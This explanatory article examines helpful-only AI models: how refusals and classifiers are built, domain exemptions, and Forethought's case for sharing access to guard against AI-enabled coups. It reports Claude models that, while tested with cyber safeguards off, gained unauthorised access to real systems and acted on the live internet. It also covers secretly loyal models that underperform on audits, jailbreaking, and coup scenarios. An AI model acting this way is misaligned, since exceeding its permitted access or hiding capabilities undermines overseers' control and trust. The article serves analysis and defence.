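# Helpful-only AI models: restricting access to the most capable systems, or sharing it under checks and balances

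## What a helpful-only model is and what is in dispute

A helpful-only model is an AI model that tries to carry out any instruction, because its developer either never trained it to refuse or later removed the refusals. The public rarely uses one. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, because their developers added safeguards to a system that would otherwise have tried to answer. Some AI companies also keep versions without these safeguards, chiefly to test what their models can do. As models get better at hacking, biology and strategic planning, people disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to use the most capable helpful-only models.

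### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each of the model's small processing units acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. The first big stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data beforehand, but the model may learn whatever they miss.

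Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't, often based on human ratings. They use these methods to make the model helpful, so that it follows instructions and completes tasks, and also to make it refuse harmful requests. Developers can train for both at once, although simple accounts put refusals second, and they go back and forth between training and testing.

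A helpful-only model is one whose refusal training has been left out or reversed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, defines the helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards". This describes the aim better than the result, because Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks.

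Despite refusal training, users still sometimes get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. This is called jailbreaking, and it can be done by rewording a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. Developers therefore add safeguards around the finished model. A classifier, which is a separate model, reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers also monitor for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal, and set account rules for who may do what. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering as "defence-in-depth", meaning that one safeguard may fail but the others remain in place.

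"Guardrails" here means all the safeguards around a model, from refusal training to account rules. Only refusal training changes the model's weights; the other safeguards are separate software and company procedures. A developer can switch those off for one customer, or for one of its own executives, without changing the model.

### One request, three answers

Suppose someone uploads a program that hospitals use to exchange patient records and asks for working code to break into it. A helpful-only model does its best to find a flaw and write the attack, whether the person asking is a security engineer hired by a hospital or an extortionist.

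A guarded model doesn't write the attack, because either its training leads it to decline or a classifier intervenes. What the user sees then depends on the product. When requests triggered the cybersecurity and biology restrictions in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the product sent them to a less powerful model and showed the user a notice, Fortune (2026) reported. For one other category of request, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without notice, which critics disliked much more.

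These guardrails block the hospital's engineer as well as the extortionist. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". What the guardrails block also changes from one version to the next. Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, so in this example a member of the public might get help finding the flaw but not exploiting it.

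A domain exemption permits a named user to do one kind of otherwise blocked work. The engineer applies for one, the company checks the application and lifts the cybersecurity block, and the model writes the attack. The biology block stays in place, so the engineer still can't get help making a biological virus spread more easily.

Anthropic already sells something close to this. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

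Mythos is a guarded model with exemptions, not a helpful-only model, although one sentence of the September system card could suggest otherwise by describing Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". Anthropic reports in the same card that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models did, and that the experts who tested its knowledge of biological weapons generally worked with a separate, helpful-only version.

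### Three things that "restriction" can mean

People who argue about restricting AI may have different limits in mind. The hospital example involved limits on what the model will do. Other limits cover who may use it or how much computation each user gets.

A developer's ability to limit who uses a model depends on how people get access to it. Most customers use a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. The developer can log those requests, block them, or close the account. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. A company that publishes the weights, as it does with an open-weight model, gives up control over both who uses the model and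 how it behaves, and it can't recall the copies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, points out that technical staff at AI companies fine-tune models all the time for their research, and that any such run could produce a model that no longer keeps to its original rules. A ban on helpful-only models would have to apply to staff whose ordinary work lets them make one.

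Compute means computing resources. Training compute is used to build a model, and it is the main reason developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference compute is used each time someone runs the model. For most of the past decade, models got better mainly because developers spent more on training. More recently, developers have also made large gains by letting a model work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, which takes inference compute.

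Two users with the same model and the same permissions can have very unequal power if one asks a single question while the other runs thousands of copies for a month. Ordinary customers are limited mostly by money. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it returns, and twice those prices for a mode that runs up to two and a half times faster. Inside an AI company, the leadership decides how much computing power each user gets. Forethought therefore warns that sharing a model may not share much power if a few people keep most of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models).

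### Two dangers that pull in opposite directions

Proliferation risk is the risk that a dangerous capability reaches many people, some of whom will misuse it. Developers test their models for such capabilities. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic could not determine with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches this threshold, and treats it as though it does. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene synthesis firms, and it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens.

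Scores like these don't show how likely an attack is, because an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that how much these obstacles still hinder attackers is hard to judge. The evidence on hacking is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

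Concentration risk is the risk that a capability held by very few people lets them seize or entrench power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Forethought argues that AI able to replace those people would remove that check, and that a small group with much stronger AI than everyone else might not need to deploy it in the army or the civil service before seizing power. A helpful-only model matters here because it is the version that doesn't refuse orders.

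The case for worrying about concentration of power rests more on argument and historical analogy than on tests of existing models. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depends on systems far more capable than those of the time. Introducing *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Tom Davidson of Forethought, host Nathan Labenz gives Davidson's estimate as roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, against perhaps 2% without AI. This is one researcher's judgement, and there is no obvious way to check it. The thin evidence makes the danger uncertain but doesn't justify putting it at zero, and a successful coup would be very hard to reverse.

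Giving fewer people access lowers the risk that someone will build a weapon, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice and resist abuse by those who still have access.

### Three positions

Some people would keep the strongest systems in few hands. They point out that sharing a model too widely is hard to undo, since published weights cannot be recalled, and that a single malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Guardrails help, but people still get round them, so it looks safer to limit access to a short list of vetted users with a legitimate need, such as engineers who fix software flaws before attackers learn of them. Some would go further and merge the development of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, into one national project. Forethought advises against that unless other risks make it necessary, but acknowledges three advantages: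 less racing between developers, more investment in safety, and better protection against theft of the weights. Defenders of restricted access can accept that the few who have it might abuse their power, and still argue that courts, boards and legislatures have a better chance of overseeing a handful of known organisations than a million strangers.

Others would spread access so that the holders can check one another. If several independent parties have the same capability, none of them gains a decisive advantage from it, and an auditor or opposition party with strong AI of its own is much harder to deceive. Forethought would vary access by type of ability. It would share strategic and general intellectual abilities with the public where possible, give hacking abilities first to those who secure critical systems, and withhold military abilities from a wide audience while having several government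 bodies oversee them. Supporters of open-weight models want wider access than that, and can point to the benefits for researchers and firms with little money. All of these groups distrust any arrangement that is safe only as long as the people at the top behave well.

Davidson also argues that nobody, including chief executives, should have a system without guardrails. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he says that every model should run with at least a classifier on top, and that a person whose job involves hacking or hazardous biology should get an exemption for that domain only. He complains that, in current practice, a request to remove some guardrails removes all of them, so an executive who merely finds the refusals annoying ends up with a model that will do anything. His proposal limits what the model will do but not how many people may use it, so it is compatible with either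 restricting access to a few users or sharing it with many.

Developers use helpful-only versions to find out how dangerous a model is, because refusals would otherwise lower its scores and hide what it can do. A strict rule that companies never train such a version would require another way to measure the danger. The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that anyone planning to seize power would turn the safeguards off, and Davidson agreed that the problem is "pretty tricky". He answered that few people set out to stage a coup. In his view, they remove obstacles to next month's work, so safeguards that barely get in the way may survive, and colleagues who understand why the safeguards exist will notice if someone tries to drop them.

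That may hold for an executive who drifts towards more power, but it is less reassuring about one who has already decided to take it. Forethought also warns that if a rule denies a capability to everyone, its guardrails have to be impossible to get round, because otherwise the one person who gets round them will be the only one with that capability.

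## Helpful-only models inside AI companies

Developers have trained helpful-only models alongside guarded ones since at least 2022, when researchers at Anthropic studied how far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they collected two sets of human judgements. Crowdworkers talked with language models, usually ones with 52 billion parameters (weights), and chose between two answers at each turn. For the first set, they asked for help with tasks such as writing and planning, and picked the better answer. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful answers, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one.

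The researchers then trained preference models, which give each answer a score that predicts what people will choose. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a three-point lead for A means a probability of about 95%. The researchers used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Rewards based only on the helpfulness judgements produced a helpful-only model, and rewards based on both sets produced a helpful and harmless one.

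The conflict was strong enough that a preference model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, presumably because the answer that best helps a would-be robber is also the more harmful one. Training on both sets largely fixed this, and worked better in larger models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model but only 1.5% in their largest. The finished helpful-only assistant was far easier to lead into harmful answers than the one trained on both sets, which was still very helpful.

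Some earlier training runs had gone wrong in the opposite direction, producing models that told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that refusing is easy to learn, since a model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline, whereas being helpful takes more skill. They got better results by including more helpfulness prompts. All of this concerns models from 2022, and we can't infer from it how much refusal training reduces usefulness today.

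At that time, training a helpful-only model was an ordinary step in making a safe one. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic project, researchers first trained purely helpful assistants and then used them as the starting point for harmless ones.

### Why companies still make them

AI companies now make helpful-only models mainly for testing, because refusals hide what a model can do. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. A helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. Only the second result is evidence of the model's capability, which is what matters if someone later jailbreaks the model or steals its weights.

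Helpful-only models are also useful for building guardrails. A classifier needs examples of what it should block, and a model that refuses harmful requests won't write many such examples. Researchers who study refusal training also need a model without it for comparison, such as the one Bai and colleagues used.

None of these uses requires many people to have a helpful-only model all the time. An evaluation lasts days or weeks, and a team that needs harmful examples about chemistry doesn't need ones about hacking.

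### Who has access

Most of the public detail is about Anthropic and comes from the company's own system cards and from its risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, praises the company for revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. The fact that Anthropic has more known failures than its competitors is therefore weak evidence that it is more careless.

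Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company gives versions of its models with reduced cyber safeguards to outside organisations that test the models' hacking ability, and to some early-access partners. Anthropic doesn't call these models helpful-only, and it describes reducing only the cybersecurity safeguards.

Even testing models without safeguards has gone badly. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, being tested with cyber safeguards off, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's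 own tests, again with cyber safeguards off. Anthropic blames the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning as well as poor security, and admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. Its ordinary classifiers block exploit writing, so they would probably have hindered the models.

Anthropic responded by adding a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to seal off the environment, check it before each evaluation, write the permitted targets and actions into the prompt, and monitor each run in real time. These safeguards allow the cyber safeguards to stay off.

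Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It is also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". Controls against accidents may not stop an executive who deliberately asks for such an agent. Anthropic doesn't state in that post who may authorise a helpful-only model, whether senior staff need anyone else's consent, or how long the company keeps one.

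An exemption for insiders can also reach people it wasn't meant for. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of them could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop even relatively unskilled attackers. The failure happened because a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. Such a setting doesn't remove refusals from a model's weights, so the contractors weren't necessarily using helpful-only models. But without logs, Anthropic would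 have struggled to find out whether anyone had misused the models.

Mowshowitz's outline of the same risk report also lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Internal rules matter more when a company doesn't release its strongest model. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release a system it calls Model 2, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. An internal model can still refuse harmful requests. But customer terms don't cover its use, so the company has to rely on its internal controls.

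AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks, but these contain few commitments that outsiders can hold them to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, often without making clear who has the final say. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may have stricter access rules than it has published. California now requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note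 that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### The case against having any

In 2025, Tom Davidson proposed putting a classifier on every system and granting exemptions for one domain at a time, which would change this practice a good deal. He argued in The Cognitive Revolution interview that nobody has a legitimate reason to use "an AI that will literally do anything". His proposal resembles least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security that each user should have only the access that the task requires.

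Davidson's colleagues at Forethought add a reason for concern that applies even if no one starts out with bad intentions. A leader who might never think of a coup on his own could ask a superintelligent helpful-only model how best to achieve his goals. The model could recommend seizing power as the best way and write a plan that lets him deny any wrongdoing. This is speculation about systems much stronger than those of 2025, and it assumes that a guarded model would detect that the conversation was heading towards a coup. But it explains why Davidson is concerned about executives who merely find refusals annoying.

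For companies that keep models without guardrails anyway, Forethought suggests letting staff use them only through an interface that logs and monitors every request, or only when several people approve. It considers senior executives the greatest threat because they can demand permissions that others can't, so the controls have to apply to them too. Logging has a drawback for the company, since a court could order it to hand over the logs as evidence.

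Suppose a security researcher at an AI company finds a flaw in the software that manages its training computers. To judge how serious the flaw is, she needs the model to analyse it and write a working exploit. As with the hospital's engineer, a domain exemption for cybersecurity would give her this help without also giving her help with pathogens.

Now suppose she asks the model to adapt the exploit so that it secretly changes the training data for the company's next model. This could give that model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests. A classifier may label the request as exploit code, which her exemption allows. The exemption therefore has to specify the systems and actions it covers, as well as the subject. For example, it could allow her to attack a test copy of the software but not the live training computers. Anthropic's instructions to outside testers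 already work this way. Forethought would add a rule that models never help anyone bypass an AI company's security or insert a secret loyalty. It would also keep the company's hacking tools away from executives and post-training staff, because they are best placed to tamper with a model.

Even with a careful exemption, some cases are hard to judge because people have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, and one conversation may not show which they intend. Forethought recommends that reviewers examine logs from many sessions alongside each user's role and duties. Reviewing logs afterwards can help stop a plan that needs many harmful answers, but it is too late to stop one that needs only a single answer.

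### Testing and fine-tuning

This scheme doesn't fully work for evaluators. Switching off the biology classifier leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so a team measuring biological capability still needs a version without them. A company could remove refusals only in the domain under test and leave the classifiers for other domains running. It isn't clear how well this would work, because training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request may make it more willing to comply with others. The remaining classifiers would catch some of those other cases.

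Monitoring can also distort a test. Anthropic points out that hacking evaluations reward a model for probing its surroundings and getting around obstacles. Its new classifier stops a run when the probing looks like an escape attempt. That is sensible after the July incidents, but it may make a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators would need to report how many runs the classifier stopped.

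Staff who can fine-tune a model pose a harder problem, since they can make a helpful-only version themselves, possibly with little training data. Some researchers have tried locking a capability behind a password by training the model to imitate a weaker one unless the password appears in the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) cites a demonstration that fine-tuning on a handful of examples was enough to recover the locked capability. Forethought suggests logging every fine-tuning run, or automatically testing whether each resulting model still follows the rules, but warns that someone might design a run to pass those tests. It offers no complete solution and calls for more research.

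Companies could respond to the evaluation problem by making a helpful-only model for each evaluation and then deleting it. Forethought proposes this in a footnote, with case-by-case approval. Someone would have to request and justify each model, and no copy would remain afterwards for an executive to use or a thief to steal. The company would have to pay for extra fine-tuning each time and rebuild the model if someone later disputed a result.

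This deals with evaluations fairly well, but it does much less to stop an employee from repeating the process in secret. Someone with the weights, some computing power and the previous fine-tuning data could do so. To prevent that, a company has to control who can copy weights and start training runs, and those controls have to apply to its leaders too.

### Models with separately unlocked capabilities

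In 2026 researchers tried to build domain exemptions into the model itself. Most guardrails leave a model's knowledge intact and try to keep the model from revealing it, so removing them makes all of that knowledge accessible at once. If the model's knowledge of virology were stored in a removable part, a helpful-only version without that part could try to answer a question about pathogens but would have little knowledge to draw on.

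The cleanest way to get this result is to train a separate model for each group of users and leave the unwanted subjects out of its data, but that is far too expensive for frontier models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same effect from one training run, using a method they call GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Their paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and researchers at Anthropic.

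A language model processes text through many layers, and each layer contains a block that holds much of what the model learns. GRAM leaves that core block in place and adds several small modules beside it, one for each sensitive domain. The output of the combined block is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training data is about virology, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. When the data is general, the core learns, and a random module is sometimes on so that the core gets used to working with or without it. After training, the company serves each user the core plus whichever modules that user may have.

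Roland and colleagues scored how well a model predicts text in a domain by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well. A score of 1 matches the ordinary model, and the ideal score for a removed capability is 0. They first tried GRAM on a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. Topics they kept scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 for separately trained models. When they removed stories about deadlines, the score for that topic fell to 0.61, against 0.65 for a model never trained on those stories. The score for a removed topic stays well above 0 because much of what helps a model predict one story also helps it predict another.

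The researchers then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as five separately trained models, with a fifth of the training compute. It also kept working when several modules were on at once, which matters for someone with two exemptions. An alternative that needs less compute, adding small adapters to a finished core model, did about as well with one domain but generally got worse when the researchers combined adapters.

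Real training data is rarely well labelled, so the researchers also removed half the labels. GRAM's average score on removed subjects was then 0.60. Filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85 because unlabelled virology papers had ended up in the general data. Restoring a removed subject by fine-tuning was also much harder with GRAM than with a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The attacker in that test had only about half a million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues expect someone with more data or compute to recover part of the capability.

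Larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, lost more of the removed subject and kept the rest. Frontier models are much larger, and the researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They didn't test post-training, which could weaken the separation. They say using GRAM in production would take significant engineering work.

GRAM has two limits that matter for Davidson's worry. First, whoever runs the model can turn a module back on, so a chief executive who controls the servers can still use every capability unless the company stores the modules separately and makes several people approve their use. Second, GRAM works best for subjects that can be separated from the rest. The abilities that Forethought fears in a coup include strategy and persuasion, which are hard to remove from a model that people also use to plan a product launch or write a speech.

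In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) start with an existing model instead of training a new one. They rewrite 84 of its internal components so that each has ten settings, from full strength down to a much reduced version. An access profile specifies a setting for every component, and the server applies the right profile when a user sends a request. They search for profiles that lower the model's scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking without harming its other abilities much. The procedure takes about 45 hours of processor time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so adding a user takes little computation compared with training another model.

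A user who must lose two capabilities gets the lower of the two settings for each component. In tests on two small models, combining restrictions this way usually kept the hazardous subjects suppressed, and often suppressed them further. The effect on usefulness was less predictable, because two profiles that did no damage separately could together damage the model's other knowledge and its fluency. Vanagas and colleagues prove that no general limit on this damage exists. On questions that the researchers had held back from the search for profiles, suppression was weaker by half or more, and for hacking it disappeared.

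Employees could also pool the answers they get. If one has an exemption for biology and another for hacking, together they can get answers in both fields, so Vanagas and colleagues require a company to check what groups of users could do as well as individuals. Their protection assumes that users can only send requests and read answers. It fails if someone changes the weights, so it could limit most employees and customers but not the staff who fine-tune models.

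## Forethought's proposal to share access so that no one holds it alone

The people who run an AI company can undo most of its technical controls. As a further defence, Forethought proposes giving other people equally capable AI, so that a leader with an unrestricted model gains little advantage over them. Its April 2025 report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why access might end up with very few people and who else should have it.

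Forethought's report is about coups, in which a small group illegally takes control of a country. Generals can do this by force, and an elected leader can do it gradually by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody there will resist. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

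In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why coup plotters don't need most of the army. Soldiers don't want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce victory. If nobody contradicts them, other units fall in line, and a tenth of the army can prevail over the rest. AI that is good at persuasion, or at breaking into military communications, would help with such a bluff, but opponents with equally good AI might expose it in time.

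### How a few people could end up with the best AI

Forethought expects the number of companies at the frontier to shrink, mainly because of cost. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres may cost hundreds of billions. Once a company has paid for a model, serving one more customer costs little, and industries with that pattern of costs tend towards monopoly.

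Automated research could widen the gap much faster. Hundreds of people now help build each leading model. If one company's AI could do their work, each model would speed up development of the next, and a rival slightly behind could soon be far behind. The leader could then protect its position by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. A government might also merge the companies' work into a single project to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states.

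Governments can get an early advantage without a merger. According to Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a US executive order gives parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's lead matters little when models improve slowly, but it could become a large advantage if AI research speeds up.

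By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Three companies are enough to check one another, so Forethought's argument for sharing access depends heavily on the forecast that one of them will move well ahead of the others.

Access could also narrow inside each company. Forethought expects companies to stop giving ordinary employees access to models' full capabilities as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could cite productivity as a reason to keep unrestricted access, and a head of state could cite national security. Researchers are less likely to lose access while they need strong models for their work, but that protection ends if AI takes over the work. Apollo Research says access to powerful internal systems already varies, from the whole company to a few teams or executives.

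A leader might also hide how capable the models are. When Forethought wrote its proposal, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. A model secretly loyal to the leader could deliberately do badly on outsiders' tests, so that only the leader knew what it could really do.

### What a sole holder could do

Exclusive access means that one person or small group can use much stronger AI than everyone else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state takes over frontier AI development and gains personal access to a huge AI workforce. He uses it to design campaign messages that win his party landslide victories, to monitor the public and to prosecute opponents selectively. He then orders a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers, and no one can stop him by the time he dissolves the legislature.

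In another scenario, the army has replaced many soldiers with robots, and a president who has the best hacking AI disables some of the robots and takes over the rest. Many of the robots may share the same flaw if one company's AI designed most of them in a hurry. The takeover would seem far-fetched if every system needed a separate attack.

A company could also build its own weapons. Private armies have always been hard to hide because they need many workers and take a long time to build, but AI could design weapons quickly and automated factories could make them with hardly any staff. AI could also help the company's leader plan. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, in another podcast interview, that AI running on 1% of a leading company's computing power might do as much plotting as a million capable people.

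Davidson told AXRP it was "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough by itself than that an army of robots openly obeying one person would be dangerous. He thinks a sole holder would most likely ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army and the government, and then use those systems. The secret factory avoids that step, but it works only if superintelligent AI can do what Davidson calls the more "sci-fi-esque" things people predict of it.

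When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson again said 10%, but added that the number was "very made up". He thought some of the necessary conditions were fairly likely, such as only a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. He thought others were less likely, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan succeeding. He supposed that two such steps might have a 40% chance each, which gives 16% when multiplied, and he treated that as close enough to 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company leader or a head of state might try. His estimate covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, so it doesn't measure how much sharing access would reduce the danger.

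### Who should have which capability

Forethought presents the choice as a table that compares coup risk with proliferation risk, depending on who can use a dangerous capability. Its reasoning is roughly as follows:

| Who can use the capability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, but only if nobody can get round the guardrails | Low, on the same condition |
| One person or small group | Very high | Low, unless someone steals the model |
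| Several trusted, independent parties | Lower, because they can check one another | Higher, because more people could misuse or leak it |
| Everyone | Lowest | High for dangerous capabilities, negligible for most others |

The risk of a coup is highest when only one party has access. Forethought therefore prefers to give several trusted parties access to dangerous capabilities and to make most other capabilities public. The trusted parties might include auditors, government institutes that test AI, and members of both the executive and the legislature.

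Forethought proposes the narrowest access for military capabilities. It would require government supervision of private companies that develop weapons that could enable a coup, and would have both the executive and the legislature oversee the government's own work. Inspectors should judge a factory by what it could make, because one that builds delivery drones might switch quickly to armed ones. To prevent any one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons, either each officer would control a small group, as in an ordinary chain of command, or several people would have to approve orders to a large group. The army should buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use AI from different companies, since otherwise a single AI company could corrupt every weapon.

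For hacking capabilities, the order in which people get access matters most. The people who secure the systems of AI companies, the armed forces and the bodies that oversee AI would get access first and fix the flaws they find. Access would then widen so that others could secure their systems too. To stop early defenders from exploiting what they find, Forethought suggests having several people oversee the work, so that nobody is the only one to know about a flaw, or having an AI monitor whoever finds a flaw until the flaw is fixed.

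AI research capabilities could be used to build secret loyalties into later models, so Forethought proposes sharing them with employees from several teams, as well as auditors and government institutes. No team or group of executives would have much better models or far more computing power than the others. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people, because they are more likely to produce a powerful unrestricted model or a secret loyalty that others can't detect.

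Strategy includes forecasting, persuasion and the everyday work of lawyers, lobbyists and campaign managers. Forethought would usually make these capabilities public, since they are useful to many people and seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe when everyone has them. If a company holds them back, it should give many trusted outsiders the same access as its own executives and the head of state. These outsiders include politicians from several parties, foreign governments, journalists and academics. Those without access should at least be able to inspect records of how others use these capabilities.

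This advice doesn't specify who counts as trusted. A president could fill the list with allies, and a company could choose auditors who depend on it for work. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, an essay that applies Forethought's argument to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, treats a model's capabilities and control over who may use it as separate risks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Davidson acknowledged on AXRP that someone still has to work out exactly which bodies should get access.

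### How the holders would check one another

Sharing access can help uncover secret loyalties. An auditor with much weaker AI than the company may not know what to look for, whereas one with equally good AI can use it to search for hidden behaviour. However, access to the finished model may not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models built with secret loyalties. Audits of the models' answers detected few of these loyalties, while checks of the training data worked well. Auditors therefore need to see how a company trained its model, as Forethought recommends.

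Davidson suggested on AXRP that companies also deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place outside their control. Auditors could then test an old model years later, with better methods. A company that built a secret loyalty into a model couldn't destroy the evidence, which might deter companies from trying. To prevent a company from depositing a harmless substitute, auditors could compare the digital fingerprints of the deposited copy and the model in use. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight would change it. This only works if the company calculates the fingerprint from the model it actually runs, so Filan proposed that the chips do the checking.

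Rival companies could audit each other too. Davidson thinks two companies would bring many of the benefits of having more, as long as they train their models separately and with different software. Each company's AI would examine the other's for secret loyalties. The army could use both, for example by letting one company's AI control a robot and the other's shut it down.

Suppose each company has a 5% chance of producing a secretly loyal model. If the two chances are independent, there is only a 0.25% chance that both models are compromised. The benefit shrinks if the same spy works at both companies, or if both train on the same corrupted data. It therefore matters that the companies develop their models separately, rather than offering one underlying model under two brand names.

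The power to shut down robots helps to prevent a coup when it is used on the plotters' robots, but it could help the coup succeed if it were used on everyone else's. Davidson pointed out earlier in the interview that plotters might succeed with 10% of an army's robots if the other 90% did nothing. The second company therefore shouldn't be able to disable the whole army by itself.

Other checks depend on holders using AI to protect themselves. Defenders who find the same flaws as an attacker can fix them before an attack. An opposition party with strategic advice as good as the president's can work out what the president is trying to do, challenge it in court and warn the public, all without needing weapons.

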